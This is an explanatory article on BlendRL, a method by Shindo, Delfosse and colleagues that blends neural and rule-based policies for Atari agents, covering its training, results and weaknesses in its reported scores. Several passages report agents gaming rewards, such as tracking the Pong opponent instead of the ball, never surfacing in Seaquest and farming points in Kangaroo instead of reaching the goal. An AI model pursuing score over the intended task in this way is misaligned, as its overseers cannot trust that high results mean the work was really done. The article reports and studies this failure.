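# BlendRL: work by Quentin Delfosse and colleagues on blending neural and symbolic policies

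## What problem was BlendRL built to solve, and what was Delfosse's part in it?

BlendRL is a method for training computer agents to play video games. A BlendRL agent chooses its moves using a weighted mixture of a neural network that processes the screen image and a set of if-then rules about the objects on the screen. Hikaru Shindo, Quentin Delfosse, Devendra Singh Dhami and Kristian Kersting presented it in Singapore in April 2025 at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences. Much of the reasoning behind it comes from papers that Delfosse led in the two years before.

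BlendRL is a reinforcement learning method, so its agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which in an Atari game usually means points. The agent's policy is the function that turns what it observes into probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to learn from the rewards alone.

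BlendRL trains its agents with a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A PPO agent has an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the return to expect from a given state. The advantage, A, is how much better or worse an action turns out than the critic estimated. Training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. PPO maximises the average of min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A), where r is the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one and "clip" keeps r within a narrow band around 1. Moving the policy further than the band allows doesn't increase this objective, so a single update is unlikely to undo what the agent has learned.

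In most current game-playing agents, the policy is a neural network that takes raw pixels as input. It needs no prior knowledge of the game and can learn to time a shot precisely, but its reasons are hard to read from its weights. A symbolic policy consists of explicit rules or a short program about named things. A person can read and correct it, but it can use only the concepts that someone has supplied, such as "ladder" or "close by". Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) add in *BlendRL* that subtle, quick movements are hard and perhaps impossible to write down as rules. They compare neural and symbolic policies to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes as instinctive and deliberate thinking, and want an agent that has both.

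### The shortcut in Pong

A high score doesn't prove that an agent has learned the game, which is why an unreadable policy is a problem. Delfosse's best-known example is Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth and a player scores by getting it past the other. In the Atari version, the computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball's height, with a small delay. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) report a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle over 100,000 frames of random play. An agent can therefore do very well by watching the opponent and mostly ignoring the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle more reliable to watch.

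Delfosse and colleagues found this through SCoBots, agents they had designed to compute relations between named objects and choose actions with a decision tree. In the tree for Pong, the move depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. So they hid the opponent, which kept playing, and tested SCoBots and ordinary neural agents on the altered game. Both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play.

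The usual diagnostics had not revealed that the neural agents were following the opponent instead of the ball. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's decision, had picked out both paddles and the ball, as one would hope. But these maps show only which inputs matter, so they look much the same whether the agent follows the ball or the opponent.

The SCoBots learned the same shortcut even though they had a list of objects and a readable tree. Because the tree was readable, Delfosse and colleagues could notice the shortcut and fix it. They removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained, and the new agents could play with the opponent visible or hidden. Finding and fixing a shortcut this way still depends on a person looking at the policy and knowing what to look for.

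### Easier games, worse scores

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) built *HackAtari* to test for such failures. The tool alters Atari games, and its first version had 50 variations on 16 games. The games' source code is not openly available, so the tool writes directly into the emulated console's memory. To make the Pong opponent "lazy", it compares the ball's position from one step to the next to detect when the ball is moving towards the agent, and during that time it keeps putting the opponent back where it stood when it hit the ball.

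They then took PPO agents trained on the original games, ran them on the altered ones, and had people do the same. The table gives average scores for five of the changes and includes a column for PPO agents trained on the altered game from the start.

| Change to the game | PPO, original game | PPO, altered game | PPO trained on altered game | People, original game | People, altered game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
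| Pong: opponent stands still after its return | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars move at one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks stay still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |

The Pong row fits the shortcut story well. The agent collapses when the opponent's paddle stops tracking the ball, and an agent trained against the lazy opponent plays well, so the network was capable of learning the altered game. (People were poor at Pong throughout. The agent's collapse took it down to about their level.)

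In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, however, even agents trained on the hazard-free game scored nothing, so a false cue learned in the original game cannot explain the failure. Delfosse and colleagues attribute the zero scores to the agents never having received a reward for reaching the end of the level. In the original games, agents could collect points lower down from the hazards that the alteration removes, and they had not learned the way up. BlendRL's rules are meant to supply the missing skill of finding a route.

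This comparison included few human players, with as few as three per average. A larger study followed in May 2025. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) observed that most robustness tests make a task harder, which hurts people as well, so they made the tasks easier. Agents built with several algorithms and network designs learned the original games, then played simplified versions without further training. About 130 people provided the comparison (the paper gives 128 participants in one place and 134 in another). People coped with the simplifications, while the agents' scores generally dropped, often steeply. The partial exceptions were SCoBots and IMPALA, a deep learning method that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once. Delfosse and Blüml mention agents that cannot cross a road on which no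 cars are driving. They list the study as a preprint, with posters at a workshop of the Reinforcement Learning Conference and at a European workshop in 2025.

This study came out after BlendRL, so it cannot have prompted the design, but it extends the argument that did. It also suggests that giving an agent objects instead of pixels is not enough, and that much depends on how the agent uses them. On a TU Darmstadt thesis page, *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts*, Delfosse says that current object-centric agents, which work from a list of objects, also do badly on simplified games.

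### Policies written as rules

Delfosse and Shindo had already tried replacing the network with logic. Delfosse, Shindo and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, introduced NUDGE, whose policy is a set of weighted logic rules. One of their test games asks the player to fetch a key, open a door and avoid enemies on the way. A rule for it reads:

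right(agent) :- type(O1, agent), type(O2, key), ¬has_key(O1), on_right(O2, O1)

The sign ":-" means "if" and "¬" means "not", so under this rule the agent goes right if it does not have the key and the key is to its right. Names such as "has_key" and "on_right" are predicates, which are properties or relations that a rule can test.

A NUDGE agent starts each decision from a symbolic state, a list of the objects on screen with their positions and other properties. For every predicate, a valuation function turns those properties into a degree of truth between 0 and 1. For example, the value of "close by" depends on the distance between two objects. The agent then applies its weighted rules to these degrees of truth, combines the rules that recommend the same action, and converts the results into probabilities over actions. Every step is differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how a small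 change in a rule's weight would change the outcome. This lets PPO tune the weights much as it tunes a network.

NUDGE searches for rules by starting with very simple ones and adding one condition at a time. It can't try every possible rule because the number grows exponentially with the number of objects and relations. It scores each candidate by how closely its action probabilities match those of a neural agent that already plays the game well, and keeps the best.

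The search spares an expert from writing the rules by hand, but someone still has to choose the predicates and program their valuation functions. In BlendRL, Shindo and colleagues address this first limit by having a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, write the predicates, valuation functions and rules from a description of the game. The second limit is fine control. The predicate "close by" can indicate that a coconut is near, but not the speed and angle that a dodge depends on. Without a predicate for punching, the rules cannot select a punch for the right reason. BlendRL leaves these situations to the neural policy.

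Both methods need a list of objects. For Atari games, it comes from OCAtari, a tool built by Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (*OCAtari*, 2023). An Atari 2600 keeps the state of a game in 128 bytes of memory, and OCAtari reads each object's type, position, size and colour from those bytes. To work out which bytes matched which object, the team let agents and people play, tracked the objects on screen by colour, and checked which bytes moved with them. They also changed bytes one by one and watched what happened to the picture. Reading from memory is on average 50 times faster than the colour-based method. In tests on seven games, OCAtari scored 94% on a measure combining missed and false detections, against 31% and 77% for two systems that learn to find objects from images. This makes experiments easier to run, but it also means that the rules in these studies work from nearly perfect information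 about the screen, which a robot with a camera would not have.

### Three games that need a route and quick reactions

Shindo and colleagues chose three Atari games for BlendRL. Pong, their first example in arguing against neural agents, is not one of them, probably because it doesn't require planning a route.

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who starts on the bottom floor and whose joey is held captive at the top. She has to reach the ladder on each floor and climb it while monkeys attack her and throw coconuts. Getting to the ladder is easy to express as a rule, such as "if the ladder is to the right on this floor, go right", but dodging a coconut or standing at the exact distance to land a punch depends on a few pixels and a few frames. The scoring makes the game even harder to learn. Delfosse and colleagues point out that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points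 than climbing to the joey, so agents that maximise points tend to stay there. When they gave SCoBots an extra reward for progress towards the joey, the agents finished the level.

In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that must collect up to six divers, shoot sharks and enemy submarines, and surface before the oxygen runs out. Surfacing at the right time takes some planning, because surfacing with no divers on board carries a penalty. According to Shindo and colleagues, purely neural PPO agents learn to avoid that penalty by never surfacing, and they shoot sharks for points until the oxygen is gone. Aiming, by contrast, requires precise alignment with a moving target, and the number of enemies rises with the score.

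Donkey Kong resembles Kangaroo. The player climbs ladders towards a princess at the top and has to jump over or avoid the barrels that an ape rolls down. The route is simple to describe, but jumping over a barrel depends on timing.

Some earlier systems put a planner in charge and let it call on a reactive network when needed. Shindo and colleagues object that this fixed hierarchy suits some situations badly. In their example, a self-driving car has time to recompute its plan on an empty motorway but must react at once in dense traffic. BlendRL runs the two policies side by side and sets the weight of each at every step.

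### Who did what

Shindo is the first author of BlendRL and Delfosse the second, followed by Dhami and Kersting. Unlike several of its predecessors, the paper has no note of equal contribution. Delfosse is listed first on NUDGE but shares equal credit with Shindo, and he shares it with Jannis Blüml on OCAtari and HackAtari and with Sebastian Sztwiertnia on the SCoBots paper. BlendRL therefore shouldn't be called Delfosse's method, though his earlier work supplied the rule-based predecessor, the object extractor, the altered games and much of the motivation. Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette proposed the underlying method for reasoning with weighted rules in 2018. Shindo led later work that built on it, including the version in BlendRL, which needs far less memory than the one in NUDGE.

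Delfosse's summary on the thesis page emphasizes what the rules leave out. It describes a language model writing a readable logic policy without being told that the player can shoot, and the neural policy taking over "in threatening states". Shindo and colleagues deliberately left shooting out of the instructions from which the model wrote the Seaquest rules, to test whether the neural policy would learn what the rules lacked. They did the same with punching in Kangaroo and jumping over barrels in Donkey Kong.

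## How does a BlendRL agent choose an action and learn?

Suppose the player in Kangaroo stands on the bottom floor, to the left of the ladder, while a monkey approaches. A BlendRL agent computes two sets of action probabilities, one with a neural network and one with rules, and draws its next action from a mixture of the two. Shindo and colleagues give numbers for the rule-based part of this computation in a very similar situation, so we can trace the decision from the screen to the action.

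### Two descriptions of one moment

The neural policy works from x, a stack of the latest screen images. *Learning Relational Concepts in Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* (Rößler, 2025), a master's thesis that extends BlendRL, specifies four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers in total. Four consecutive frames show a coconut's speed and direction as well as the position visible in a single frame.

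The logic policy takes the symbolic state, z, as input. OCAtari reads the console's memory to fill in z, a table with one row per object. In Rößler's version, the table has 49 rows in Kangaroo and 42 in Seaquest. Each row holds four numbers: whether the object is present, its horizontal position, its vertical position, and either its orientation or a value such as the oxygen level. The table doesn't include speeds, which is one reason to leave dodging to the neural network.

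The network is the usual one for Atari games. Three convolutional layers scan the frames for local patterns, a further layer condenses the result into 512 numbers, and the last layer gives a score to each of the 18 possible joystick actions. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

### From objects to action probabilities

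The logic side first applies valuation functions. For "above" in Seaquest, the function is sigmoid((y_player − y_object)/γ) × p, where y is the distance down from the top of the screen, p is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it isn't, and γ sets how gradual the change is. The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An object level with the player is "above" to degree 0.5, one higher by γ to degree 0.73, and one higher by 3γ to degree 0.95.

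The agent then applies its rules to these degrees of truth. One Kangaroo rule is to go up if the player is on a ladder and on the same floor as that ladder. Another is to go right if the player is to the left of a ladder on the same floor.

In the example, "same floor" has a truth value of 0.9, "on ladder" 0.3 and "left of ladder" 0.8. (The paper prints "right of" for the last one, but the rule for going right needs "left of", and the paper's result follows only with that reading.) The agent multiplies the values of conditions joined by "and", so going up gets 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and going right gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Softmax turns these values into probabilities of about 0.39 for up and 0.61 for right.

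This procedure is called differentiable forward reasoning, "forward" because it starts from the facts and derives whatever the rules allow.

The example has only one ladder, but the rules apply to any ladder. With three ladders on the screen, the agent makes three copies of each rule, one per ladder, and has to combine their results. Going right makes sense if the condition holds for any of the ladders, so it needs an "or". BlendRL uses a soft version of the maximum, known as log-sum-exp:

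softor(v₁, …, vₙ) = γ · log(exp(v₁/γ) + … + exp(vₙ/γ))

The γ here is a separate smoothing constant, which Rößler sets to 0.01. If the three copies have the values 0.72, 0.10 and 0.05, the result is 0.72 to several decimal places. Rößler explains the choice of log-sum-exp by comparing it with the textbook "or" for probabilities, v₁ + v₂ − v₁v₂. Two conditions with the value 0.5 give 0.75 under that formula, but about 0.51 under log-sum-exp. An ordinary maximum would also avoid inflating the result, but training could then adjust only the largest value. Log-sum-exp lets training adjust the others too, though less and less as γ shrinks.

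Each rule also has a weight that scales its value. In the example, every weight is 1. In a trained Kangaroo agent, Shindo and colleagues report weights of 0.73 for the "up" rule and 0.74 for the "right" rule. With these weights, the two values in the example fall to 0.20 and 0.53, and the probabilities become 0.42 and 0.58.

The logic policy favors its top action only mildly. The trained weights printed in the paper are all 1 or less, so every action value lies between 0 and 1. Under softmax, an action with a rule can then be at most e (about 2.7) times as likely as any other action with a rule. Even if "right" were completely true and "up" and "left" completely false, an agent that applied softmax as the paper describes would go right only 58% of the time. Over many steps, that should still get the player to the ladder. The network's scores have no such limit, so it can make one action almost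 certain.

### Mixing the two policies

The blending module sets how much each policy counts. In its main version, it is a second, smaller set of weighted rules about the same objects. The trained Kangaroo agent has three of these blending rules. Two favour the neural policy, one when a monkey is close by (weight 0.78) and the other when a coconut is close by (weight 0.51). The third favours the logic policy when nothing is near the player (weight 0.11).

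The agent computes how true each condition is, multiplies by the rule's weight, and turns the totals for "neural" and "logic" into two shares that add up to 1. The neural policy's share is the blending weight, β. A nearby monkey raises it and an empty floor lowers it. The final policy is:

π(s) = β · π_neural(x) + (1 − β) · π_logic(z)

The table continues the example. The logic column comes from the paper's numbers, but the neural column and both values of β are invented for illustration. β is 0.8 when the monkey is close and 0.1 when nothing is nearby. The network's probabilities are the same in both cases to isolate the effect of β, although in a real game they would change with the screen.

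| Action | Neural policy | Logic policy | Mixture, β = 0.8 | Mixture, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punch | 0.70 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Right | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Up | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Drawing from this mixture is equivalent to picking the neural policy with probability β and the logic policy otherwise, then drawing an action from the chosen policy. The agent never averages "punch" and "right" into a third action. If no rule recommends an action, its probability can't exceed β. For example, if no rule recommends punching and β = 0.1, the agent can't punch more than 10% of the time, even if the neural policy gives punching a probability of 1.

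Shindo and colleagues mention two variants. One replaces the mixture with a hard switch, which gives the neural policy full control when β is above 0.5 and none otherwise. In the example, where β = 0.8, the switch would make a punch 70% likely instead of 56%. A switch makes it clear which policy produced an action, but a tiny change in β around 0.5 can change the behaviour completely. The switch is also a step function, with a slope of zero almost everywhere, so training cannot use that slope to tune the blending weights.

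The other variant computes β with a neural network that takes pixels as input. It needs no blending rules and suits games where nobody can say in advance when to react and when to follow the route. But a person can no longer read why control shifted, and this variant scored lower in the paper's tests.

### Learning from the result

BlendRL trains the mixture with PPO, so the ratio r in PPO's objective compares the mixture's new probability for an action with its old one. If an action turned out better than expected, training can make it more likely by changing the network, the rule weights or the blending weights, and in practice it changes all three at once.

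Under the mixing formula, a small increase in β changes an action's probability in proportion to π_neural − π_logic for that action. If a punch turns out well in the example, training raises β, because the network gave punching a probability of 0.70 and the rules gave it 0. If a step to the right turns out well, training lowers β, because the network gave that step 0.10 and the rules gave it 0.61. Training changes β by adjusting the weights of the blending rules, so each adjustment also affects every other state with a monkey nearby. β also multiplies the effect of any change in the network, so the network learns mainly from states where β is already high.

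BlendRL also has two critics, one for each description of the game, and mixes their estimates with the same β:

V(s) = β · V_pixels(x) + (1 − β) · V_objects(z)

The pixel critic shares its convolutional layers with the neural policy. The object critic is a small network with hidden layers of 120 and 60 units that takes the symbolic state as input. Neither critic uses logic, because each estimates a quantity rather than choosing between named actions. Suppose the critics estimate returns of 12 and 7 and β is 0.8 (invented numbers). The blended estimate is then 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 7 = 11. If a punch earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state that is also worth 11, the one-step advantage is 1 + 0.99 × 11 − 11 = 0.89, where the factor 0.99 discounts later rewards. Because the advantage is positive, training makes the punch more likely.

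Because the same β blends both the policies and the critics, the error of the value estimate in Rößler's statement of the training objective depends on the blending module as well as on the critics. Training can therefore shift β towards the neural policy in some states because the pixel critic predicts returns better there, even if that policy doesn't choose better actions.

Shindo and colleagues were also concerned that the agent might come to rely on one policy and ignore the other. They added a bonus for keeping β away from the extremes, the entropy of the blend:

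H(β) = −β log β − (1 − β) log(1 − β)

With natural logarithms, this entropy is 0.69 at β = 0.5 and 0.20 at β = 0.95. (The paper's plot of it peaks at 1.0, which corresponds to base-2 logarithms.) The bonus enters the objective with a coefficient of 0.01, so moving β from 0.95 back to 0.5 adds only about 0.005 to the objective. However, the bonus pushes β towards 0.5 more strongly as β gets closer to 0 or 1.

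The bonus is calculated separately for each state, so it fits its purpose only loosely. An agent that gave the network full control near monkeys and the rules full control elsewhere would use both policies, and its behaviour would be easy to follow, but it would earn no bonus, just like an agent that had dropped one policy for good. The bonus therefore favours gradual transitions between the policies over abrupt ones.

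Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, a later method built on BlendRL, write out the full loss, which training minimises:

L = average of [c_VF · L_VF − L_CLIP − c_AE · H(π) − c_BE · H(β)]

L_VF is the squared error of the blended value estimate. L_CLIP is PPO's clipped objective, which has a minus sign because training should increase it. H(π) is the entropy of the action probabilities, and rewarding it keeps the agent trying different actions. H(β) is the blending bonus. The GRAIL experiments use coefficients of 0.5 for the value error and 0.01 for each entropy term.

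Training adjusts only the weights and leaves the rules and their valuation functions fixed. Rößler argues that this makes the problem much easier. If the meaning of "left of ladder" were also changing, a low reward could come from a bad concept, a bad rule weight or the wrong policy being in control, and the agent could not tell which. With fixed concepts, the network can learn almost independently of the logic policy.

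### Hundreds of games at once

PPO learns from batches of recent play, which are more varied when they come from many games running in parallel. Each game needs its own copy of the reasoning, so memory limits how many can run at once.

A reasoner must track facts, such as "the player is left of ladder 1", and copies of rules with specific objects filled in. The older method, which Delfosse and colleagues used in NUDGE, stores them in a table with a cell for every pairing of a fact and a rule copy. With G facts and C rule copies, memory grows in proportion to G × C. Most of the table's cells are useless because each rule copy involves only a few facts.

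BlendRL instead uses a graph. *Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Shindo, Pfanschilling and colleagues, 2023) developed this graph for reasoning about images. It has one node per fact and one per rule copy, and links each rule copy only to its own conditions and its conclusion. The agent passes the degrees of truth along the links to the rule copies, multiplies them, and passes the weighted results to the actions. Memory use then grows in proportion to G + C. With 100 facts and 100 rule copies of two conditions each, the table has 10,000 cells, while the graph has 200 nodes and 300 links. On two small test problems, the graph produced almost the same truth values as the table-based method.

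For Seaquest, on a graphics card with 40 gigabytes of memory, the table allowed at most about 100 parallel games and the graph more than 500. Shindo and colleagues call this memory efficiency the key to training BlendRL successfully. Their main settings were:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Parallel games | 512 |
| Steps per game between rounds of updates | 128 |
| Total steps | 20 million |
| Learning rate for the network, rule weights and blending module | 0.00025 each |
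| Discount factor for later rewards | 0.99 |
| PPO clipping band (ε) | 0.1 |
| Coefficients of the two entropy terms | 0.01 each |

Each round of updates draws on 512 × 128 = 65,536 decisions, so 20 million steps amount to about 305 rounds.

Later experiments used fewer parallel games and trained for longer. *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options* (Ye, Chau and colleagues, 2026) used 128 games and 40 million steps, and the GRAIL experiments on the full games used 32 games and 60 million steps. Training therefore does not strictly require hundreds of parallel games, although neither paper isolates their effect. These differences also matter when comparing scores from these papers.

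Shindo and colleagues also changed two of the training games, Kangaroo and Donkey Kong. In both, the first level repeats and the player starts at a random position. In Kangaroo, monkeys still throw coconuts, but none fall from the top of the screen. In Rößler's description of his own Kangaroo experiments, the random start is on the middle or upper floor. An agent that starts there has much less to climb before it first gets the reward for reaching the joey, which helps with the problem that makes Kangaroo hard for ordinary PPO.

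### Rules without a planner

The logic policy supplies a route without planning, meaning that it doesn't predict what will happen after an action or compare sequences of moves. The rule "go right if the ladder is to the right" applies at every step until the player reaches the ladder, when the rule for climbing takes over. If two ladders on the same floor, one on each side of the player, matched the rules equally well, "left" and "right" would get the same value and the agent would have no basis for choosing between them, whereas a planner could work out which ladder led to the top.

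Shindo and colleagues contrast BlendRL with planner-led systems such as RePReL (2021), in which a planner divides a task into subtasks and reinforcement learning agents learn to carry them out. Only these agents output moves. In BlendRL, the neural and symbolic policies both output probabilities over the same joystick actions, so PPO can train them together on the same rewards.

Ye and colleagues combine the two arrangements in a later agent, H²RL. They keep BlendRL's mixture, blended value estimate and entropy bonus, but their rules choose among separately trained skills, such as climbing or dealing with enemies, and the chosen skill produces the joystick action. H²RL's rules can therefore lead to a punch, which BlendRL's Kangaroo rules cannot. After this first phase of training, they discard the rules and continue with the network alone, because reasoning over symbols at every step slows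 an agent down. A BlendRL agent keeps its rules during play, so for each action it has to extract the objects, evaluate both rule sets and run the network.

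## How well does BlendRL play, and what happens when the game changes?

In Shindo and colleagues' tests, BlendRL scored higher than the other agents in Kangaroo, Seaquest and Donkey Kong. The table shows average scores for BlendRL and four of the other agents, with human-normalised scores in brackets. "PPO" is an agent with a neural network and no rules. DQN (deep Q-network) is an older kind of neural agent that estimates the return of each possible action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate.

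| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Donkey Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlendRL | 12,619 (474%) | 4,204 (95%) | 3,541 (48%) |
| PPO | 790 (26%) | 837 (15%) | 2,080 (28%) |
| DQN | 2,696 (98%) | 2,794 (61%) | 253 (3%) |
| NUDGE | 3,058 (112%) | 64 (−4%) | 122 (2%) |
| SCoBots | 4,050 (150%) | 2,411 (52%) | 427 (6%) |
| Human reference | 2,739 | 4,425 | 7,320 |
| Random play | 100 | 215.5 | not listed |

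A human-normalised score puts random play at 0% and the human reference at 100%:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

For BlendRL in Kangaroo, this is (12,619 − 100) / (2,739 − 100) = 4.74, or 474%. The paper lists no random score for Donkey Kong, but its percentages for that game match a random score of 0.

NUDGE is the most informative agent to compare with BlendRL, because Shindo and colleagues gave both the same rules and training settings. The main difference is that NUDGE had no neural policy. In Kangaroo, NUDGE scored 3,058 points, and BlendRL scored about four times as many. In Seaquest, NUDGE did worse than random play, probably because its rules don't cover shooting.

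### The human reference in Seaquest

The BlendRL paper's human score for Seaquest, 4,425, is almost certainly a misprint, apparently caused by a dropped zero. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), a paper on neural agents for Atari games, lists 40,425.8. Its random score for Seaquest (215.5) and its human and random scores for Kangaroo (2,739 and 100) exactly match those in the BlendRL paper.

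With the full human reference score of 40,425.8, BlendRL's normalised score in Seaquest is (4,204 − 215.5) / (40,425.8 − 215.5), or 9.9%. The other agents' scores also fall, DQN's from 61% to 6% and SCoBots' from 52% to 5%. BlendRL therefore keeps its lead, but its score is about a tenth of the human reference rather than nearly equal to it.

The Donkey Kong reference score, 7,320, has a different weakness. It is also the human average in the HackAtari comparison, which had few human players.

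Shindo and colleagues modified two of the three games but left Seaquest unchanged, so its scores are easier to compare with those in other papers. The 2015 paper reports 14,498 points for double DQN, an improved version of DQN, and 37,362 for its own "dueling" network. Those agents trained under different conditions and started from positions taken from human play, but BlendRL's 4,204 would not have been a high score for a neural Atari agent even in 2015. BlendRL's lead in Seaquest is over readable agents and weak neural baselines.

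### Different versions of the games

BlendRL played the modified versions of Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, but some of the scores in the comparison come from the original games.

The human reference for Kangaroo is one of them. The DQN scores for Kangaroo and Seaquest seem to be two more, because they match those in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which compares ordinary DQN with a version trained on many machines. In that test, each agent started from 100 positions sampled from a professional player's games and was scored only on the points it earned from there. The same paper reports DQN's Seaquest score as 6.41% of the human level, while the BlendRL paper reports 61.3% for the same score. Shindo and colleagues also took SCoBots scores from earlier work when available.

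The 474% figure for Kangaroo compares an agent playing a modified game with a person playing the original. The modified game is probably easier, since no coconuts fall from the top and the player never moves on to later stages.

Shindo and colleagues trained their own PPO agents, which may have been unusually weak. Ye and colleagues later trained PPO in the same three games for 40 million steps instead of 20 million, also with the first stage repeating in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong. Their agents averaged 14,592 points in Kangaroo, 3,247 in Seaquest and 4,536 in Donkey Kong. On points alone, they beat BlendRL's published scores in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong and come fairly close in Seaquest. DQN also did better, reaching 3,205 points in Donkey Kong, where Shindo and colleagues had measured 253. The longer training may account for part of the difference, and the two teams may not have used identical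 versions of the games.

These PPO agents had not learned to play Kangaroo properly, though. Ye and colleagues checked how far up the agents climbed in six test games for each of five training runs, and none reached the second floor. Like earlier agents, they stayed in a corner and attacked whatever came. Their score of 14,592 points is still 549% of the human reference by the formula above.

This makes the score a poor measure of whether BlendRL does what it is meant to do. A neural agent can match or beat BlendRL on points while ignoring the joey. It would be better to measure whether BlendRL reaches the joey and rescues the divers, but the original paper's main table does not show this.

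### Games without enemies or barrels

Shindo and colleagues came closer to answering that question when they used HackAtari to remove the enemies from Kangaroo and Seaquest and the barrels from Donkey Kong. They trained agents with the hazards present, then ran them on these safer versions. PPO scored nothing in any of the three games, while BlendRL still collected reward in all of them.

The result fits the design, since BlendRL's rules still lead the agent to the ladders and the divers, and nothing prompts the blending module to favor the network when no enemy is close by. Shindo and colleagues conclude that BlendRL can still complete the tasks. They also mention a version of Kangaroo with the ladders moved but report no separate score for it. That version would be a good test of whether the agent follows the ladders or a memorized path.

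It is hard to tell how well BlendRL did, because the returns seem to be on a different scale from the headline scores. The same problem affects a test of the blending module, in which Shindo and colleagues replaced the blending rules with a neural network. The table shows the numbers side by side, with the spread after each "±".

| Agent and game | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Donkey Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
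| BlendRL, headline score | 12,619 ± 132 | 4,204 ± 10 | 3,541 ± 43 |
| BlendRL, no enemies or barrels | 187 ± 120 | 113 ± 106 | 263 ± 124 |
| PPO, no enemies or barrels | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BlendRL with blending rules | 186 ± 12 | 39.9 ± 7.1 | not tested |
| BlendRL with neural blending | 91.6 ± 43.6 | 17.8 ± 0.6 | not tested |

BlendRL's headline score is 68 times its return in the blending test in Kangaroo, and 105 times in Seaquest. The two results should be close, because the standard agent is the version with blending rules. Dividing every score by a constant can't explain the gap, since the two factors differ. The smaller numbers may count rewards under a special training scheme instead of the game's own points, but Delfosse and colleagues don't say whether they do.

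The conclusion depends on the scale of the enemy-free returns. If it is the same as in the blending test, BlendRL did as well in Kangaroo without enemies (187) as with them (186), and better in Seaquest. If the returns are game points, BlendRL kept less than 2% of its score in Kangaroo and about 3% in Seaquest. It would also be far behind the people in the HackAtari comparison, who scored much higher in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong without hazards than with them.

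A score of zero means the same on either scale, so PPO's zeros support the claim that BlendRL keeps some useful behaviour where PPO keeps none. The test is weaker evidence that BlendRL plays reliably, because in Seaquest the spread across the ten random seeds is almost as large as the average, so some runs probably achieved very little.

### Changing the blending module and hiding objects

The test of the blending module compares agents on one scale, so its ranking is easier to trust. In both Kangaroo and Seaquest, BlendRL's return was about twice as high with blending rules as with a neural blending module. The results with neural blending also varied much more in Kangaroo.

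Shindo and colleagues suggest that blending rules help because the agent uses both policies instead of settling on one. They tracked the entropy of the blend and found it consistently higher with the rules. Their explanation is plausible, but a module that gave each policy half the weight in every state would have the highest possible entropy without choosing between them, so the higher return is stronger evidence for the rules.

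The blending rules depend on the list of objects, however, and Shindo and colleagues tested what happens when that list is incomplete. During play, but not during training, they hid each detected object from the agent with a fixed probability, from 10% to 50%. They measured average returns and the length of each game over ten episodes.

Performance fell considerably. If a monkey is missing from the list, the rule for a nearby monkey does not apply, and the rule for having nothing nearby may apply instead. The agent then gives the logic policy more weight just when it needs to dodge or punch. The monkey is still in the network's pixel input, but the network has less influence on the action. So an error in the list affects both the rules for moving and the weight given to each policy.

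Returns generally fell more than game length did. The exception was Seaquest, where games became much shorter. Shindo and colleagues attribute this to the game's many enemies and the constant need to react. They expect training with hidden objects would make the agent more robust, but they did not test this. All their other experiments used the nearly perfect list of objects from the console's memory.

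### High returns without rescues

The April 2026 paper on GRAIL provides the most direct evidence on whether BlendRL achieves the games' objectives. GRAIL builds on BlendRL but learns the meaning of spatial predicates such as "left of" through play. To test GRAIL, Shindo and colleagues retrained BlendRL on the full games, with the enemies present, and counted goal completions as well as points. A goal meant reaching the joey in Kangaroo and rescuing all six divers in Seaquest. They averaged the results over three training runs, with 100 episodes for each.

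In Seaquest, BlendRL had the highest return of all the agents, 4,706 points, but never completed a rescue. Only versions of GRAIL completed any, and the best of these, which started from GPT-4o's descriptions of the predicates, averaged 1.05 per episode.

BlendRL did much better by this measure in Kangaroo, where it reached the joey 3.48 times per episode. The version of GRAIL with the highest return, 8,155 points, reached it only 0.79 times. BlendRL's route-finding rules evidently work even with monkeys around, which the original scores alone could not show.

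The Seaquest result is hard to reconcile with the original BlendRL paper. Shindo and colleagues wrote that the agent used its logic policy to collect divers and surface when needed, and its neural policy to line up with enemies and shoot them. They supported this with a high return and plots of how the blending weight changed. But in the retest, the agent rescued no divers and its return was still slightly higher than the original 4,204, so a return of that size is not evidence that an agent rescues divers.

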